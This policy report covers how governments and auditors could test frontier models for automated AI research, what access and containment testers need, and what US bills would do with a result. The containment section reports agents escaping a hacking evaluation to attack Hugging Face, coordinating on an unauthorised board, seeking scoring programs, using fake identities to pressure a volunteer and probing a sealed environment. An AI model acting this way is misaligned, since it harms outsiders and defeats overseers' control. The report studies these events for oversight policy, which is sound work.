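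Testing a model from inside a company can also change how it behaves. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which found that models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. With AI company employees, their answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical, although the effects were small on average. An evaluator using a staff account might therefore get different results from one using a customer's account. The staff account is probably the right choice for a test of AI research, because staff will be the ones using the model for research.

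### Who pays private auditors

Illinois requires large developers to have an outside audit every year. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a similar rule to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York's dropped theirs after fierce opposition. Under both states' laws, developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. In their Carnegie report on SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

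An audit rule alone would not make developers test a model's ability to do AI research. The Illinois law lets developers decide which capabilities are dangerous, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its safety framework even if the company had not tested for that ability.

The larger difficulty is that when a company hires its own auditor, the auditor's income depends on keeping the company happy. Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year, $2 million of it from Northfield. If the firm reports that people reviewed only 62% of Northfield's code changes, when Northfield claimed 80%, it risks losing 40% of its revenue to a rival that counts every click on "approve" as a review. Standards would fall even without bribery if Northfield chose the more lenient firm each year.

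The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires independent external evaluators to have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. One modest fee from the developer would probably not count as dependence, but 40% of the evaluator's revenue should.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes further for experts that the Commission appoints. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider shared owners, managers, staff and resources. This is a good standard, but a strict reading could rule out many people who know how to test a frontier model, since AI companies are their natural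 clients.

The United States could avoid most of the conflict of interest by collecting a fee from each developer and having CAISI assign the auditors. At the prices estimated earlier, testing ten models a year would cost about $2.5 million, or $500,000 each for five companies. That is 0.0025% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. Inspecting company records would cost more, but finding qualified people would probably be harder than finding the money. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and the companies are competing for the same people.

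### Britain's tests

AISI offers the closest working example of a civilian office that tests for this capability. By the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. The report sorts its autonomy tests into three groups:

- precursor tasks, which measure skills a model would need before it could do something hazardous
- simplified AI research and development tasks
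- simplified self-replication tasks, which measure whether a model could copy itself onto other computers

The third group matters for control as well as research, because a model that could copy itself elsewhere would be harder to shut down, even if it were bad at designing its successor. AISI built a separate benchmark, RepliBench, to detect early signs of the ability to self-replicate.

*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reported that tests of autonomy had found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but only in controlled experiments. It also reported that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That remained true for about seven months, until AISI's own hacking tests went wrong in July 2026.

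Some of AISI's later work relates less directly to AI research. According to its list of publications, AISI updated its method for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research in April 2026. The method measures a model's conduct more than its skill, but a company that leaves research to its models needs to know both. In October, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. The task closely resembles PaperBench, though AISI wanted to learn whether restricting access to such tools would work.

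AISI has also studied how computing budgets affect scores. In its hacking tests, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, to compare models over time. It later found that higher limits change both measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve. A regulator would therefore need two results for each model, one at a fixed budget to show the trend and one at a large budget to show what a rich company could get from it.

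AISI has published much more about models' ability to hack than about their ability to do AI research. Between January and late October 2026, it published posts on the hacking abilities of several named models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, but none devoted to a named model's ability to do AI research. Its letter to the prime minister shows that it takes the subject seriously, so it may have unpublished results.

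AISI has no power to compel a company to take part. It has tested leading models before release because the companies agreed, and they have good reason to, since they get free expert testing and a government's goodwill. Those incentives would be weaker for a model that a company kept only for its own research. AISI could ask to test such a model, but it could do nothing if the company refused or never disclosed it.

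### What European law says and allows

The EU has the opposite arrangement, with strong legal powers and little record of using them. Its AI Act mainly requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details.

An appendix to the Code lists model capabilities that could be sources of "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale. The list includes capabilities "to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" and, separately, "to automate AI research and development".

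Neither is among the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. According to the entry on loss of control, it may emerge from self-improvement or from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". A signatory therefore has to consider whether automated research could lead to losing control of a model, but it has no clear duty to assess the chance that research will go too fast for society to keep up while people remain in control.

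The Code requires careful testing, with enough effort to bring out a model's full ability and to catch deliberate underperformance, but it does not prescribe a test or a passing score. Testers should get enough computing power to repeat their runs, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That is four weeks, about twice METR's minimum for measuring a time horizon.

Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no more capable or risky than one the company has already judged safe, which would rarely apply to a new leader in AI research. The second is for a company that searches for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. This exception could matter a lot because there are so few qualified evaluators. CSIS notes that the industry objected to the requirement as going beyond the AI Act.

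The biggest gap is in the coverage of internal models. The Code calls for lighter tests throughout a model's development and a full assessment before it goes on the market, so it covers a model that staff use for several months before release. But AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that the AI Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. On that reading, the rules don't cover a model that a company trains and uses solely for its own AI research. Northfield could keep its best research model for internal use and sell a weaker one in the EU.

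The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand information and access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask it to withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

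*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model when the information it already has is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission does not routinely test every new model, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluations.

Once the Commission decides to examine a model, the July regulation allows it to request access to the model's source code, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the computers that host it. This can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing. In an emergency, it can temporarily keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation. Very few regulators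 have such detailed rights to look inside an AI model, though the article on access does not mention interviews with staff.

The European Commission has begun enforcing the EU AI Act cautiously. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported in late August that more than 30 companies had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. A spokesman described this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. Wilson Sonsini says that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if the dialogues fail.

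Staffing may limit the EU's AI Office more than the law does. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The right to inspect source code is little use without people who can understand it. Europe is the better model for American legislators on access rights, and Britain is the better model for building a team that can use them.

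### The access testers would need

An ordinary pre-deployment test needs little more than a connection to the model, but a good test of AI research ability needs five more kinds of access, each of which poses risks to security and trade secrets.

| Access | Why the test needs it | Security cost | Trade-secret cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest internal version | Public models may be months behind | Another route by which someone could steal the weights | Shows how far ahead the company is and what it will release next |
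| Reduced safeguards | Refusals and blocked actions lower the score | A model with fewer limits can do more harm if it gets loose | Low, though it may show how the safeguards work |
| The company's research tools | Staff get better results with them than testers would with their own | An agent could damage or copy valuable code | Very high, because the tools contain the company's training methods |
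| Large computing budget | Scores often rise with more computing | Agents can do more, faster, before anyone notices | Moderate, because costs and speeds reveal efficiency |
| Staff and logs | Only these show how much research AI really does | Logs can contain passwords and known weaknesses | Very high, because they show which ideas worked |

The safest way to provide the first three is to keep everything on the company's computers. The company would set up an isolated copy of its research environment, with the model, the tools and some real training code, and the testers would bring their tasks to it. The weights would never leave those computers, and a mistake by the model could not damage the company's actual research. However, the company could watch the test and learn the tasks. The Code forbids signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of evaluators' tests without permission,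 and an American agreement could copy that rule.

Tests of a model's ability to do AI research may not require turning off every safeguard. AISI disables hacking filters in its cyber tests because they would block the hacking those tests are meant to measure. Rewriting training code rarely requires hacking, so testers could leave these filters on, check whether the filters blocked any legitimate work, and turn them off only for the affected tasks.

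Computing could be the most expensive item. If testers gave a model the same budget as 100 of OpenAI's heavy users, who each spend $23,000 a day on AI, five days would cost $11.5 million, more than CAISI's regular annual budget. At the median researcher's $2,400 a day, it would still cost $1.2 million. The company would have to donate the computing, which would take chips away from its research. A law should therefore set the amount in advance so that testers and the company don't have to negotiate it before every test.

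Access to staff and logs is the most sensitive kind because it covers the whole company, not just one model. An evaluator who read Northfield's messages for a month would know which experiments had failed, which could save a rival a lot of money. Evaluators who work at several companies should therefore keep separate records for each and wait a year or so before taking a job at any of them. A random sample of logs, with names and passwords removed, would be enough to check most of the measures of automation, and interviews could cover the rest.

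### Why testers must contain what they test

The case for giving testers a powerful model with fewer safeguards depends on whether they can control it. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that neither a leading company nor a leading government institute could do so reliably.

In the first, OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills when they escaped the exercise and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI moved to contain them and later paused some training of its latest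 models for two weeks.

The second began on 25 July, nine days after Hugging Face's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

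Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because one agent's sustained effort accounted for most of the activity, and later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. AISI is also unsure whether the agents understood that their actions were real.

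Several of the causes were ordinary mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough. It stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, but that alert came from general security monitoring on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

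AISI has since tightened its tests. Staff must now justify internet access each time, and AISI is adding finer controls on what agents can reach online, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. In September it studied the same kind of behaviour in simulations, where no outsider could get hurt. The Next Web reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

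Both incidents happened in hacking tests, but a test of AI research creates many of the same conditions. The agent in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had internet access for six days. An agent trying to reproduce a paper could search for the original researchers' private code, and one trying to raise a score could search for the scoring program, as OpenAI's agents apparently did.

However, tests of AI research should be easier to contain than tests of hacking. Testers could give the agent an offline copy of the scientific literature and the software it needs, which would also stop it from looking up the answers. They could also keep agents separate from one another. If agents share messages or leftover files, their attempts are no longer independent, and the test result becomes unreliable even if nobody outside is harmed.

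Some of the protections conflict. Switching off a company's logs keeps the test tasks secret, but it also removes one way to notice an agent misbehaving. Testers who ask for this must do their own live monitoring and have someone ready to stop the run at any hour. Isolation also has limits. In April, AISI placed an agent in a sealed test environment, and despite countermeasures the agent worked out the institute's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

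A law could require an outside body to check that a tester's environment can contain a powerful unreleased model before the tester receives it. AISI intends to have METR review its July incident independently. A similar review of a private auditor would be straightforward, and one of CAISI would be possible. Reviewing an intelligence agency would be hardest, because the agency would have to let outsiders into a secret facility or ask the public to trust that the AI agents it tested had stayed inside the test environment.

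## What the government could do with a test result

If CAISI found today that a model could run an entire AI research programme without help, no one would be legally required to respond. Several proposals in Congress would change that. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, and in November 2026 its chief executive outlined a stronger law. The proposals range from compulsory testing to a permanent ban. The proposals that would give the government the most power over a model's release would not necessarily do the most about self-improvement.

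The table runs roughly from the weakest powers to the strongest.

| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers action | Who decides | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy Department | A developer's refusal to take part | Energy Department, with Congress settling long-term rules | Part of the definition of superintelligence |
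| AEGIS draft (Anthropic) | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Not among the risks that allow a halt |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan and, at first, Obernolte) | Independent verification organizations | A model the regulator finds dangerous | A regulator in Commerce | No direct limit |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Any release of an advanced model | A regulator in Commerce | No direct limit |
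| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | CAISI sets limits; the Commerce Secretary can block or halt | Limits on capability growth; minimum human oversight |
| Amodei's outline | Government or licensed private testers | A much more capable model, or a threshold passed without matching safety | A government agency | Wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next |
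| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Independent auditors inside companies | A self-improving or unlicensed model | A new federal agency | Banned until safeguards exist and the agency approves |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | No testing role reported | AI that surpasses human intellect | Congress, in the law itself | Covered only through the ban and a pause |

### Compulsory tests and court orders

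Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the oldest of these bills in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for a bad result. The department would use the results to help write a plan for permanent oversight, which it would send to Congress.

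Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, would let the government stop a model only in an emergency. The company confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating the text among lawmakers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), there must be a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control will cause harm on the scale that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

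A test of AI research ability would almost never meet those conditions, because any harm from faster research would come from a later model and so would not be imminent. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the draft would bar the rest of the federal government from halting a model's "development, deployment or internal use", so no other agency could step in.

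Anthropic's June 2026 framework went further. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, including automated research that could speed up the other three risks, and for an agency able to block or withdraw models. By October, automated research was no longer among the grounds for a halt, and the agency had to go through a judge. Unlike the state laws, the framework would apply in full to a company that sells nothing, as long as it trained very large models and spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

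### Power to block a release

The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of a dangerous model. It would also require developers to manage severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It began as the safety section of the Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft.

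The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains that the larger draft would move CAISI out of NIST, put it in charge of the auditors and authorise $100 million a year for it. That is ten times what Congress now gives the office. Without money on that scale, a power to block models would depend on staff with little time to examine them.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, but the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. It still has no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could block a model for being dangerous, but without such standards the law would not specify in advance whether a high score in AI research counted as dangerous.

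Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require a licence before any advanced model's release. A model would therefore have to wait until officials approved it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act's blocking power it would go on sale unless they stopped it.

Requiring a licence to release a model would do less to slow self-improvement than even a modest rule about internal use, because a company that failed to get the licence could still use the model for its own research.

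### The SAFE AI Act draft

Of the congressional proposals, the SAFE AI Act draft most directly ties testing to what happens inside a company. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released it around the start of December 2026. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

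The draft bill's most important provision would let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues, who quote these passages, say these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the first bill to tackle self-improvement directly, although Representative Ro Khanna had announced plans for a ban in September.

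A test would contribute to such an order in several steps. Suppose CAISI has adopted a standard under which a 50% time horizon above 40 hours leads to an inspection. Northfield finishes a model, and the evaluators at the company run the engineering tasks before Northfield's engineers can use it widely. The model scores 50 hours, so the evaluators examine how the company used its previous model. They find that people properly reviewed only 62% of code changes and that AI chose and launched a third of the experiments without anyone checking.

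CAISI now has grounds for an order about oversight. The order might require that at least 75% of changes be properly reviewed and that a named researcher approve every large experiment. Northfield could use its new model as long as it met those terms. The evaluators would sample the logs each month. If the company ignored the order, the Secretary could block the model's release. The draft's emergency halting orders would matter more if they covered internal use.

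A limit on the growth of capabilities would be harder to apply. CAISI might allow horizons to double no more than once every six months, so a company with a 30-hour model in January could have a 60-hour model in July. But nobody knows a model's horizon until the model exists. Northfield could spend $1 billion on a training run and then learn that the model was over the limit.

Limiting computing power avoids that problem, because officials can check it beforehand, but it doesn't limit improvements in algorithms. If CAISI let training computing double each year while algorithms improved threefold, effective computing power would grow sixfold a year. If automated research then raised the algorithmic gain to ninefold, effective computing power would grow eighteenfold without the company breaking the limit. The faster self-improvement became, the less a computing cap would restrain progress.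 The oversight rule is the better tool for this risk, provided that CAISI's definition of "meaningful" requires more than clicking "approve".

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, which would cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. This liability would not extend to a model speeding up AI research, because there is no victim who could sue until a later model harms someone.

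Timing is the draft's biggest weakness. The Secretary would get the emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not apply for 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in between. Regulations can also arrive late. Khan notes in a review of OpenAI's blueprint that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

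Congress could fix part of this by phasing in the measures. The embedded evaluators and a simple duty of human review could start within three months, since neither depends on a new scientific method. Limits on capability growth could wait until CAISI knew how to measure it.

### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They are one of five principles in the law he outlines, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a broader power to pace frontier development. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely.

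The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, according to Parekh's summary of the plan in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases. The fifth principle would stop companies from training or deploying models that passed certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

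The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, says that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and that a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which exempts safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen this period.

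The wait would slow fast development proportionally more than slow development. Suppose each model takes 120 days to build, and work on the next cannot start until the newest model can help. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle from 120 days to 210, an increase of 75%. If automation cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle from 30 days to 120, making it four times as long. In practice, staff would keep working with the older model during the wait, so the delay would be smaller.

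A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds a year in which each new model helped to build the next, however fast the research became. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14 days 26. The rule does not limit how much models improve in each round.

A mandatory wait would also give officials time to test each new model before it began research. Preparing a model, running the tests and reporting the results could take about a month, which fits within 60 days but not within 14. Officials could extend the wait if the model's score was high or if the company's staff could not keep up with reviewing its work. Without tests, the agency would have little basis for deciding when to extend the wait.

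To decide whether a model counts as new, the agency should compare it with the last model that went through a wait, not with the previous update. Suppose the wait applied only to a model at least 20% more capable than the previous update, by whatever measure the agency chose. A company could then release ten updates, each 5% better than the one before, and raise capability by about 63% without triggering the wait.

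The exemption for safety work would also be difficult to police. A better method for training models to follow instructions makes them both safer and more useful. A company could call almost any project of this kind safety research, so evaluators would have to look at the work itself.

### Bans

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license training and deployment and place auditors inside every frontier company. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), which relies on CNBC's account of a summary.

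Under this law, officials could restrict a model without a high test score, and a company would need good evidence to get permission. The ban's scope would depend on how the law defined recursive self-improvement. The loose definition would cover every company whose models help write its training code, including all the leading ones, while the strict one would cover nothing that anyone has publicly shown to exist. A ban that began at a stated level of autonomy would be easier to enforce than one based on either definition.

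The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. It would also pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, according to Common Dreams (2026). The pause would stop most of the important automated research regardless of test results. The permanent ban would still need a test, because someone would have to decide when a model had surpassed people, and current models already surpass people at only some kinds of work.

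### Why make the consequences binding

The main argument for binding rules is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI paused its biggest training run to tighten security, which was expensive, but it released Astra even after outside testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe. A rule that applied to every American company would remove at least the fear of losing to a domestic rival.

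Schiff made the same case at a technology summit in October, saying there was "too much of a collective action problem" to rely on voluntary promises, as MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports. Anthropic's experience fits his argument. It chose a 14-day wait for itself but recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone, most likely because a long wait hurts a company much more when its competitors don't have to wait.

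Some opponents of regulation would rely on product liability instead. Amodei wants both, and argues that complying with a safety law should not shield a company from lawsuits. The case for liability alone is particularly weak for self-improvement, because a court could take years to trace harm from one model back to the automated research that produced it, and by then the company would have built many more models.

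### Licensing and the misuse of power

Testing could turn into licensing if officials who can run a test come to expect companies to wait for the result. Large companies can bear that delay more easily than small ones. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, argues that rules aimed at companies with "armies of lawyers" let those companies write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker.

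Congress can reduce this danger by covering only the biggest spenders on AI research, as most of the proposals more or less try to do. A startup that uses someone else's model would not need a self-improvement test. The law could also set a deadline for officials to object, with an extension if they gave reasons. Refusing to pass a law would not prevent licensing, as the June restrictions on Anthropic's models showed.

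That episode is better evidence for Le Pogam's other complaint, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Political influence seems to have mattered more than CAISI's tests, and the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Officials with the power to limit the pace of research would be tempted to use it to favour one company over another.

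Anthropic's AEGIS draft would limit the government's power to halt a model by involving a judge and letting only the Commerce Department act. These protections are real, but the draft's standard is so narrow that self-improvement would never qualify. Congress could keep judicial review and write a standard that includes automated research. For example, it could let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model for 14 days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. It could also require officials to publish their criteria and give the company their evidence.

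### Rivals abroad

American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day delay could use up a quarter to half of that lead. The actual loss would be smaller because the older model would keep working during the wait, but the loss would recur with each new model.

Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead in other ways, mainly by tightening controls on chip exports. TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* agrees and argues that the lead is larger than Amodei thinks. Some evidence suggests that chip controls alone would not be enough. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-country race in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In that model, having fewer chips does not make the follower stop sprinting,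 but coming to believe that a catastrophe would be more damaging does. If that is right, sharing what American tests find about dangerous models might slow China as much as another round of export controls.

The same article points out that arms treaties could limit missiles because satellites could count them, whereas a data centre where a model is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. This is a serious obstacle to a treaty on self-improvement, but a much weaker objection to a domestic law, because evaluators could work inside the company and read the logs.

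A halt would give foreign competitors the largest advantage of any measure, and human oversight would give them one of the smallest. A company whose staff check its models' work loses some speed, but it is also less likely to train its next model on unnoticed errors or sabotage. Amodei's rules would slow companies more, and the case for them depends on how close full automation is.

### Acting on uncertain measurements

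A company ordered to stop because of a test result would have good reason to challenge the order in court, because there is no agreed method for measuring self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, could be 11 hours or more than 270. Nathan Lambert, a writer on AI, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal.

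METR's latest work shows that the wording of a law's trigger can determine whether the law applies to a developer. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed perhaps 80% of the increase to AI doing AI research, according to Freedom Bunker. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI's help would be 1.2, so AI made the work about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic would therefore be covered today by a law that took effect when the pace of progress doubled, but not by one that required AI alone to have doubled it.

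Uncertainty is a good argument against halting a project because of one score, but a poor one against every other response. The proof that officials need should depend on what a mistake would cost. If *C* is the cost of acting when there was no danger, *H* is the harm that acting would prevent, and *p* is the chance that the danger is real, then acting is worthwhile when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

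Suppose the possible harm is $10 billion. Inspecting a company's records, at a cost of $10 million, would be justified if the chance of that harm were above 0.1%. A three-month halt that cost $2.5 billion would be justified only if the chance were above 25%. These amounts are invented, and officials would struggle to estimate the real ones. But even with rough estimates, an inspection would be justified at a much lower chance of harm than a halt.

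Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draw the opposite conclusion from the uncertainty. According to Common Dreams, they argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, and companies would continue "with a stamp of approval". They are right that passing a test would not show a model to be safe. A law could keep the oversight rules in force for every frontier model, including those with low scores, so that no test result amounted to permission to automate everything.

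### Whether the rules would do enough

Several critics think that Amodei's plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, said that nothing in it "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". The waiting period would still allow four to six generations of models a year, and if each were better at research than the last, progress could be much faster than it is today. The fifth principle could address this by blocking models whose safety had not kept up, but only if the law defined the safety thresholds.

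Companies might also comply only on paper. TheZvi doubts that anyone can write risk report requirements that a determined company could not game, and points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety document for California's law and another for its own use. This is a reason to prefer rules that outsiders can check, such as a waiting period or a sample of reviewed code, over rules that mainly require a company to describe its plans.

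Others doubt Anthropic's commitment. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of the essay, but pointed out that the company had backed only one federal bill, AEGIS, which does little of what Amodei recommends. In October, he had called that draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. AEGIS would override some state laws, and Amodei now opposes broad federal preemption. As a test, Bullock suggests writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic whether it supports it.

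### Prospects in Congress

No binding proposal is likely to become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December, Trahan had published her revision without him, though she said they were still talking.

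Every bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, including H.R. 10180. Sponsors can introduce the same text again, but it gets a new number and has to start again in committee. The deadline matters less for the SAFE AI Act and AEGIS, because they are only drafts.

The November elections improved the chances of the stronger proposals. Democrats will control Congress from January, according to Hashim and colleagues, so supporters of regulation will have more say over which bills get hearings. The public also seems receptive, since 80,000 Hours reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast.

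Passing a law will still take Republican votes. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The three strongest frontier AI bills now before Congress have one Republican sponsor among them, on the SAFE AI Act draft.

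Trump might not veto every bill. His administration has already blocked models, and his Super Intelligence Force may recommend mandatory incident reports. He would probably sign a bill giving the Commerce Department a clear emergency power more readily than one limiting how fast American companies could improve their models. In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks, which may have a better chance of reaching 60 votes than a bill written by one party.

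Disclosure and outside audits are probably the easiest parts to pass. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says both the large developers and safety advocates already support them. A law limited to those parts could still address self-improvement if it required auditors to test models' AI research ability before wide internal use and to check how much of the work people actually review. The sponsors could later add a waiting period or a power to halt research, once officials had a year or two of results to guide them, though by then the research might be moving much faster.
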